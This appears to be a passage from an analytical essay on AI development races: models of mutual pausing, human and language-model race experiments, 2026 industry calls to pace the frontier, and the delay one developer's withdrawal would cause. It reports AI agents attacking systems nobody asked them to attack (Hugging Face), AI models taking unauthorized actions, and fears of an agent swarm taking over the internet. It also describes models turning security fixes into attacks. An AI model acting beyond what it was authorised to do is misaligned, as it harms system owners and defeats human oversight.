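| Smaller winner's advantage: W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty: W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

A self-interested state therefore has reason to pause alongside its rival once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. It has reason to pause while its rival races only once the catastrophe would be almost nine times as bad. Both thresholds are lower if the winner gains less or luck matters more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar range. When players must be either always safe or always unsafe, both choices are stable if the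 maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%.

A large lead can remove the need for trust. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is still 5. The leader does better by pausing even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway. Knowing that the leader will pause, the state behind does better by pausing too. If C is 2, however, the state behind races while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and in that case the leader is right that the other state would not pause in return.

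They also argue that states increasingly see the cost of uncontrolled AI as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not show whether any government puts C above 1.59, let alone 8.86. The model also does not predict which outcome two states will reach when racing and restraint are both stable.

### More developers and different estimates of risk

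Both models of pacing and pausing have only two players, whereas several companies are building advanced AI. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for why visible stopping ends a race works for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow. But Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a stable pause less likely.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models any number of labs, each choosing how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In an illustrative case with three labs, each devotes 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed the rule that maximised their joint payoff, this share would fall to 0.06% and the risk to 6%. If one lab adopts the same limit alone, the other two cut their shares only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

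The rivals' response accounts for little of even that reduction. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the total danger. Under the OR rule from the earlier examples, one lab's withdrawal would not directly lower the risk.

Whether rivals slow down also depends on how many there are. In Gan's model of N labs, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps by surviving, and speed up if it is less. This multiplier is 0 with two labs, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 with three labs and 15 with five. A two-player model may therefore overstate how readily restraint spreads.

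The models simplify in other ways that could matter. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, so neither can respond to the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh's September model allows responses, but safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and no new firm can enter if both slow down. The firms in that model also care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they counted some of the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

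Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the risk and agrees about it. Suppose firm A correctly puts the effective hazard at 0.9 in the September example, but firm B thinks it is 0.4. B then values racing at 1/(3 − 1 + 0.4), or 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 it expects from pacing. B will race however much it trusts A, so A is right to predict that B would carry on, and A's belief is not what makes B race. To change B's plan, A would have to change B's estimate of the danger. Giving up a profitable lead might help, if B took it as a sign that A knew something B did not.

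## Evidence on how rivals respond to restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's conditions show when restraint could be stable, but not how real rivals behave when one developer holds back. Researchers have begun to study this by putting people and language models into simplified AI races. The behaviour of the leading AI companies, which have been publicly calling for a slowdown since September 2026, also provides some evidence.

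### People in a two-player race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs. Each player ran a company racing the other player's to develop a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development, knowing each other's previous move and current progress.

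A Safe move advanced a company one step, and an Unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more in that round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it.

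A company that won or tied could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A company that finished behind faced no such risk.

These rules imply the following average totals for a company if each side makes the same move throughout.

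| This company | Its rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a company does best by matching its rival, as the reciprocating rival did in the earlier examples. But players could mix Safe and Unsafe moves within a race, which makes restraint more fragile than it appears from the table. In a nine-round race between two Safe companies, one company can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move if the other doesn't catch up. Even in the highest-risk group, its chance of a setback would be only 10%, and its average payoff would rise from 59 to about 99. Participants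 played Unsafe often in every group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. For someone who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People were also more likely to switch from Unsafe to Safe after their opponent played Safe. The players' moves therefore looked like strategic complements, but many people still played Unsafe against opponents who were playing Safe.

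After a round in which both had played Safe, each step that a participant was behind also raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves (p = 0.113). If the effect is real, a developer that slows down alone comes under growing pressure to abandon restraint as its rival's lead grows.

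When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of playing Unsafe again. The estimates therefore don't support the hope that a rival will relax once it is comfortably ahead.

These findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their original predictions had failed. The researchers also warn that each move depends on everything both players did before, so the figures show associations, not the effect of any one move. A cleaner test of the rival premise would assign some players to play Safe whatever their opponents did, and compare how those opponents responded.

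### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game and in versions with three, four and five companies. In each round, every model received a description of the race so far and chose without seeing the others' choices. Some prompts also described the company's executive, for instance as someone who believed that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that they gain only at each other's expense.

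Before interpreting the moves, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 questions on topics such as the rules, the payoffs and the state of play. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or relabelling the two moves, could change a model's later moves even though the game was the same. Some of what looks like a strategy towards a rival may therefore be a reaction to the wording.

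The models did not follow a common policy. Individual models tended towards extremes, while people's play was more varied. Two models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to the level of risk, an opponent's last move or being ahead. Similarly, how hard an AI company is racing now may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a rival's restraint.

Adding companies weakens the incentive for restraint in this game, because a tie splits the prize more ways. At a maximum risk of 60%, two companies that always play Safe average 59 each, and one that switched to always playing Unsafe would get 48.6. With three companies, each gets about 36 if all play Safe, but one that switched alone would get about 46, so universal restraint is no longer stable. However, the models' overall rate of Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of companies. The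 relationship between a company's rank and its choices also varied with the model and the description of the executive. Pham and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory and do not claim to have isolated the effect of adding a competitor.

Neither study can show whether a real company would stop building if another did, because playing Safe in these games means developing more slowly, and somebody always wins the race. The results are evidence only about how fast rivals build, which also matters for the sameness premise.

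The danger in the experiments was also different, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. No player needed to fear a rival's recklessness. In the models of pacing and pausing, fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone made mutual restraint attractive. Players in the experiments learned about every move immediately, while actual companies can conceal a training run for months. The players also had no investors or governments to answer to.

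### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei published his call for slower capability gains on September 12, 2026. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

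Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

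Rivals endorsed the idea within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes an AI lab, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon. Hassabis agreed that evening but added that the details needed work.

The White House was less receptive. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles and said his administration did not want to lose its edge over China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz), meaning rules that suit large companies and burden small ones.

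On September 29, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the campaign had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. But the administration had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

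China's response is harder to establish. Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude there in September. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) dismissed the American appeal as an attempt to keep control of the market, and pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models. The newspaper is state-run, but its articles are not government policy. A hotline would need some Chinese cooperation, though a country can report accidents without slowing its AI development.

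### Statements and changes in behaviour

The companies' statements show that they would like a joint slowdown, or at least want to appear to, but not what any of them would do if another slowed first. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That is closer to the trust dilemma described earlier, since the assurance would be enough to make them slow down.

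Some developers had changed their behaviour before the September essay. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training and slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

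By Amodei's second essay, on November 30, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

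Anthropic made these sacrifices without waiting for its rivals, but it is less clear how much they slow it down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

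The same doubt would apply to a rival that announced a delay. It would be slowing down only if its capabilities advanced more slowly than they otherwise would have. Postponing a product launch isn't enough if the company keeps improving the model internally, and neither is cancelling a training run if the chips go to another one. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work it had to do, may have cost the company a lot of money, but it isn't a slowdown either.

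The slowdown counts against the rival premise only if it was also a response to another developer's restraint. OpenAI paused in August, before Amodei's call, after an accident of its own. That accident also alarmed Anthropic, so the two companies could have slowed at the same time without either influencing the other, just as the chip shortage in the earlier example stopped every developer at once. On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen report that these statements came within hours of Amodei's essay. That is too soon for either company to have changed its research in response to the delay he disclosed. Both statements also concern limits that everyone would share.

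Amodei offers some evidence that rivals respond to Anthropic. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of a company he runs, and it concerns safety practices that help with hiring, which competitors can copy without slowing down.

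He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If so, rivals' speed depends partly on Anthropic's, and a defence of building that treats their progress as fixed leaves out Anthropic's effect on it. This doesn't establish how much rivals would slow if Anthropic did.

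### Pausing to see who follows

A developer could test how rivals respond to restraint by pausing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed a conditional pause in reply to Scott Alexander's case against unilateral stopping. One leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research. It would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others did not pause in response, it would resume training.

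The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It would also invite other companies and governments to help adapt the definition over time, so that it fit better with what they were doing.

The condition limits what the company can lose. Suppose A and B are both building and have the payoffs of the reciprocating rival, spread evenly over a year: 1 each if both build, 2 each if both refrain, and 0 for a developer that refrains alone. Suppose also that if B follows A, it does so after a tenth of the year, or about five weeks. An unconditional year-long pause is worthwhile for A only if the chance that B follows is above 56%. If A resumes after five weeks when B has not followed, the pause is worthwhile if that chance is above 11%.

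The second figure assumes that A can restart without further loss. If A lost another 0.2 by restarting, because customers or staff had left, it would need a 27% chance. The numbers are invented, but a developer that is 80% sure its rivals would carry on could still have good reason to check whether they would.

The condition may also change what rivals do. Suppose B would get 3 by building alone, as in the earlier game where building is always the better choice. B would exploit a permanent pause, because joining would give it only 2. But if A is certain to resume building unless B joins, B must choose at the deadline between a renewed race worth 1 and a joint pause worth 2. B would join, as long as it expected A to notice and restart if B later cheated. But B would do best to keep building until the deadline, so in the first few weeks it would look exactly like a rival that was never going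 to stop.

Irving acknowledges that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier for a company to accept than an unconditional one, even though it is a smaller commitment. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' strategy, which is "not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on".

A rough calculation shows how ambiguous the evidence could be. Suppose A starts out 30% sure that B would follow its pause. A rival that would follow has a 60% chance of visibly slowing by the deadline, and any other rival has a 20% chance of appearing to slow, perhaps because of a security problem. If A sees B slow down, its confidence that B is following should rise only to 56%. If A sees no slowdown, its confidence should fall to 18%. That is still above the 11% at which the pause looked worthwhile, so people inside A could argue for extending the pause just when A had promised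 to end it.

Anthropic's six-week delay is not a test of this kind, because it depends on Anthropic's own standards for security and alignment, not on what its rivals do, and the company's other research continues. For a real test, the company would have to set a deadline and define "following" in advance, for example as a rival starting no new frontier training run for two months. The evaluators that Anthropic has let in could check this if its rivals admitted them too. They could confirm that a run had stopped, but they might still disagree about whether the pause was the reason.

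## How much delay one developer's withdrawal buys

Even if rivals would certainly carry on without A, they may need time to do what A would have done first. A's withdrawal would then delay advanced AI, and the sameness premise would be false.

### The date in the description

Suppose, as before, that A would finish in 2027, and that B and C would finish in 2029 whatever A does. If A withdrew, advanced AI would still exist by the end of 2030, but not by the end of 2028. Its eventual development can therefore be overdetermined even though A is pivotal to whether it exists by the end of 2028. To describe its own effect, a developer that says someone else would build the system also needs to say by when.

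The essay *On Inevitability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "inevitable", because it covers the whole future of humanity. Almost anything will happen on that timescale, but that doesn't mean we may as well do it today. The essay proposes "n-inevitable" instead, meaning bound to happen within n years. It argues that superintelligence is not inevitable within ten years, because only a couple of companies can advance the frontier and doing so costs them hundreds of billions of dollars.

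### A race with constant odds

Economists have a simple model for estimating how much time one competitor's withdrawal adds. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, described firms racing for an invention whose whole reward goes to the first to succeed. Each firm's research gives it a constant success rate, λ. A rate of 0.1 a year means that a firm working alone would take ten years on average. When several firms work independently, their rates add up, so for n equal developers:

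Expected wait with n developers = 1/(nλ)

Expected wait with n − 1 developers = 1/((n − 1)λ)

Delay from one withdrawal = 1/(n(n − 1)λ)

With five developers and λ = 0.1, the expected wait is 1/0.5, or 2 years. If one withdraws, the expected wait rises to 1/0.4, or 2.5 years, a delay of half a year.

The half-year is an average over two cases. If a rival would have beaten A anyway, A's withdrawal delays nothing. If A would have been first, the world must wait for one of the four rivals to succeed. That wait averages 2.5 years however long the rivals have been working, because their odds don't improve with time in this model. A has a one-in-five chance of being first, so the average delay is one-fifth of 2.5 years, or half a year.

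The same numbers show how A's influence depends on the date. Suppose the race begins in January 2027 and the rivals' success rates don't change if A leaves.

| Outcome | Probability with A | Probability without A | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by the end of 2028 | 63.2% | 55.1% | 8.1 |
| By the end of 2031 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 5.3 |
| By the end of 2036 | 99.33% | 98.17% | 1.16 |
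| By the end of 2046 | 99.995% | 99.966% | 0.03 |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The difference is the chance that A is pivotal, meaning that A succeeds by the date and nobody else does. A could correctly say that it hardly affects whether advanced AI exists in 2046, but it has about a one-in-twelve chance of determining whether advanced AI exists by the end of 2028.

The delay shrinks quickly as the field grows. With λ still at 0.1, one withdrawal adds 5 years to a race between two developers, 20 months to a race between three and about 6 weeks to a race between ten. The delay is also shorter when developers are likely to succeed soon. If each of five developers had a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected wait would be under 5 months and one withdrawal would add only about 5 weeks. Someone who expects advanced AI very soon should therefore expect one developer's withdrawal to cause little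 delay, unless that developer is well ahead.

### Unequal developers and rivals who react

Real developers are not equal, and they respond to one another. The table changes one assumption at a time. The expected wait with A in the race is 2 years in every row.

| Change to the five-developer race | Combined rate without A | Expected wait without A | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2.50 years | 6 months |
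| A leads, with 60% of the total success rate | 0.20 | 5.00 years | 3 years |
| A trails, with 4% of the total success rate | 0.48 | 2.08 years | 1 month |
| A newcomer as good as A joins a year later | 0.40, then 0.50 | 2.16 years | 2 months |
| Rivals hire enough of A's staff to recover half its rate | 0.45 | 2.22 years | 2.7 months |
| Rivals invest more because A has gone | 0.43 | 2.32 years | 3.8 months |
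| Rivals invest less because A has gone | 0.39 | 2.56 years | 6.7 months |
| Rivals each lose a fifth of their rate without A's work to learn from | 0.32 | 3.13 years | 13.5 months |

In Loury's model, a developer's chance of being first equals its share of the total success rate. The expected delay from its withdrawal is that share multiplied by the expected wait without that developer, so if the leader in the table withdraws, the delay is 60% of 5 years, or 3 years. The delay depends much more on how good the remaining competitors are than on how many there are.

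A's exit may draw in a newcomer, which shortens the delay. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyses a race in which a firm's chance of success depends on how long it has been doing research. If two firms would both lose money by racing until one succeeded, even a tiny head start for one firm keeps the other out. When the leader leaves, the other firm has a reason to start, but it has no experience, so it cannot replace the leader straight away.

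Existing rivals can shorten the delay by hiring the withdrawing developer's researchers. According to *On Inevitability*, so few people can advance the frontier that they keep moving between the same companies. A developer that closes its laboratory may therefore lose its best researchers to rivals. If it moves them to other work instead, as Irving proposed for a conditional pause, they won't contribute to a rival's progress for as long as they stay.

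In economic models, rivals could spend more or less on research after one firm withdraws. Loury assumed that a firm pays for its research at the start. With fewer rivals, that payment is less likely to be wasted, so the remaining firms invest more, which makes the firms' efforts strategic substitutes. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed instead that firms mostly pay as they go and stop paying when anyone succeeds. The remaining firms then invest less, because a rival is less likely to succeed first and they have less need to hurry, so their efforts are strategic complements.

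The table's two investment rows apply these models, assuming that the success rate rises with the square root of spending and that firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Each remaining developer's success rate rises by about 8% under Loury's assumption and falls by about 2% under Lee and Wilde's. To make up fully for A's withdrawal, they would have to raise their rates by 25%. Loury's results rule that out under a fairly mild condition, because adding firms always brings the first success sooner, even though each firm does less. AI companies commit money to data centres years ahead but pay for staff and electricity as they go, so each assumption partly fits them.

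### How far behind the followers are

The constant-rate model does not account for AI developers building on their earlier work. When progress accumulates, A's withdrawal causes a delay equal to the gap between when A would have finished and when the next developer does, or no delay if A would not have finished first. Researchers have not measured that gap for advanced AI, but they have measured how long followers take to match the leaders' existing models.

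Most of these estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines several benchmarks. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since the first proprietary model with at least the same score became publicly available. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the figures depend on when it is measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4.

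Followers are further behind in some fields, such as cybersecurity, than in general ability. For general ability, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI published Barry's estimate for cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested cyber skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

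The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap.

All these estimates compare open-weight developers with the proprietary companies as a group, but if only one proprietary company withdrew, the others would remain. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's general index (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Had either company never built its model, the top score would have been the same. The open-weight lag is a better guide to the delay if all the proprietary companies stopped together, and even that lag is only months.

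Released models are an imperfect guide to who was first because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is longer than the measured one if the leaders did so, and shorter if the followers did.

### When followers learn from the leader

An observed lag is the time a follower takes to match a leader that is still ahead of it. If the follower relies on the leader's work, it would take longer without the leader.

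Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers with less computing power benefit from those with more by reconstructing their methods from public information, hiring people who know those methods, and training models on their outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. A breakthrough can also help rivals just by showing that something is possible, which makes them willing to spend heavily on it.

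Suppose A is a year from advanced AI and B, the next developer, is six months behind A. If B could keep up its pace without A, A's withdrawal would delay advanced AI by six months. But suppose B moves only half as fast once it has nothing to copy. B spends six months catching up to the work A has already published, then two years making the remaining progress, which A would have made in one. Advanced AI arrives after 30 months instead of 12, so the delay is 18 months, three times the observed lag.

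Epoch AI doubts that copying methods alone can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, and a lab that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps more than copying methods, and may reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several. But if the leader stops producing better models, followers soon have nothing new to learn from its outputs.

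A long delay is more likely if all the leading companies stop than if only one does. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so those two would struggle to advance the frontier at its present speed. OpenAI and Google would not face that obstacle if Anthropic left, though they too would lose a source of ideas. The followers' observed lag could overstate the delay if they copy only because it is cheaper than original research, and would spend more on their own ideas once they had no one to copy.

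### Simultaneous invention

History offers some evidence on how soon a second inventor would have succeeded. Without Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone would hardly have been delayed, since Elisha Gray reached the patent office a few hours after Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), argues that many supposedly heroic inventors similarly narrowly beat rivals to the same invention.

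The sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 examples of multiple discovery, but they don't show how common such races are, because his list leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun), Matt Clancy reviews attempts to measure the rate and concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas people know will be big but not for the rest. Potter summarises Clancy's tentative figures in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*: about 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. Potter adds that the evidence on inventions varies greatly between studies.

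Simultaneous inventions are harder to count than simultaneous scientific discoveries, partly because of how inventors get credit. According to INSEAD Knowledge, science rewards whoever is first but lets several teams share the credit, and one method uses this to find papers reporting the same discovery. Technological invention doesn't allow credit to be shared in this way, so there may be little record of a second inventor.

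Low measured rates of duplicate invention can understate how replaceable inventors were. Once a discovery is public, others stop looking for it, so researchers who count duplicates will miss everyone who would have succeeded a year later. Merton made a similar case about science. As Brooke recounts in the *London Review of Books*, he regarded discoveries by a single person as "forestalled multiples", and cited scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence that others were close behind. In the terms used earlier, forestalled multiples are cases of pre-emption.

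Merton's argument explains why a low rate of duplication doesn't prove that an inventor was irreplaceable, but it doesn't establish that a replacement was coming. Scientists could worry about rivals who were nowhere near an answer. Even if Merton was right that someone else would have made the discovery, we still wouldn't know whether they would have needed a month or thirty years.

Advanced AI resembles the cases where duplication is common, since everyone knows it would be valuable and several well-funded companies are pursuing it with similar methods. That supports the claim that someone would build it eventually. But these companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so their parallel progress is weaker evidence than Bell's and Gray's that each would have succeeded just as soon without the others.

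### What the extra time is worth

Postponing a catastrophe has some value even if nothing else changes, because people live longer before it happens. A delay is worth much more if it also makes the catastrophe less likely. Whether it does depends on what happens to safety work in the meantime.

Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 2 years if developer A builds it and in 2.5 years if A withdraws. If it arrives in 2 years, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and each further year of safety work at the present pace would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. For simplicity, assume the risk depends only on how much safety work people have done by then, not on how careful the builder is.

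| What A does | Safety work by arrival, in years at the present pace | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 2 | 20% |
| Withdraws, and safety work continues at the same pace | 2.5 | 19.0% |
| Withdraws, but nobody makes progress in the extra time | 2 | 20% |
| Moves its staff to safety, raising everyone's combined pace by half | 3.75 | 16.6% |
| Closes, having done half of all safety work | 1.25 | 21.6% |

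The half-year delay itself removes one percentage point of risk. What A does with its researchers matters more, and could make withdrawing increase the risk overall. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing cannot represent this effect, because it has safety advancing at a constant speed whatever the firms do. Anthropic's warning that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research by pausing corresponds to the last row. To support that warning, Anthropic would have to show that it does a large share of the safety research and that it could not continue this research without building more capable models.

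A recent case in cybersecurity shows how people can use a delay. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish without help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same paper warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had strong abilities of the same kind.

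Those months, though, came from building a model and limiting its release, not from refusing to build it. The defenders used the model to find the flaws. If Anthropic had never trained it, Zhipu AI might have needed longer to reach the same level, but the defenders would have had to prepare with weaker tools.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users receive the repaired software. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers published the fixes but before users received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

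## Whether the replacement would be worse

Even if a rival would finish on the same day as A, the sameness premise holds only if the rival's system would be about as dangerous as A's. Anthropic in effect denies this when it warns that the least careful developers would set the pace if a responsible one paused. Amodei's remark about authoritarian powers raises a different worry, that a rival might misuse a system that works perfectly.

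### An excuse and a justification

A developer can offer "someone else will build it" as an excuse, meaning that its choice makes no difference to the harm, or as a justification, meaning that its choice reduces the harm because whoever took its place would do more.

As we saw with Anthropic's case for building, a developer cannot claim both that its work makes no difference to the risk of a given outcome and that its work lowers that risk. If A tells critics the first and recruits the second, it is giving two different figures for the same probability.

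A can consistently use the two defences for different outcomes. Perhaps advanced AI will exist by the end of 2030 whatever A does, but is less likely to cause a catastrophe if A builds it. A can also present the defences as alternatives, claiming that at best it makes the outcome safer and at worst it is no better than its rivals and changes nothing. That is also consistent, but it leaves out the possibility that A makes the outcome worse by building advanced AI.

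The difference between the justification and the excuse matters when A is tempted to lower its standards. If A cuts its safety work to keep up with a rival, the justification weakens with each cut and fails once A is as careless as the rival, which is when the excuse becomes available. A developer that switches from the justification to the excuse as its standards fall will always have a defence, so it helps to ask early which one it is relying on.

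### George and his replacement

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in 1973 in which the replacement would be worse. George, a chemist, is offered a job at a factory that makes chemical weapons, which he deeply opposes. If he refuses, someone else will take the job and pursue the work with far more zeal. George's choice therefore makes a difference, since the factory will make more progress without him. Williams nonetheless thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his integrity.

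In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) develops the argument for taking such jobs. He measures the difference people make by comparing them with their replacements. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and the next applicant would save nine, Sophie saves one additional life a week by taking the job.

MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harmful work. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes others worse off only if she causes more carbon dioxide emissions than the next applicant would have. She may well cause fewer, because she cares about the climate and the typical applicant does not. She also plans to give much of her salary to charity. He concludes that the people climate change will hurt most would want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

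MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. But MacAskill grants Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument, and he does not defend taking what he calls reprehensible jobs, such as contract killing, to give the money away.

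The argument is harder to apply to an AI company. George and Sophie each fill a single post, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking the job, but A's reckless rival can carry on building advanced AI even if A builds it too. A has then added a competitor instead of replacing one. Schindler also did less harm by producing less, whereas a developer that wants to be first has to produce at least as much as its rivals.

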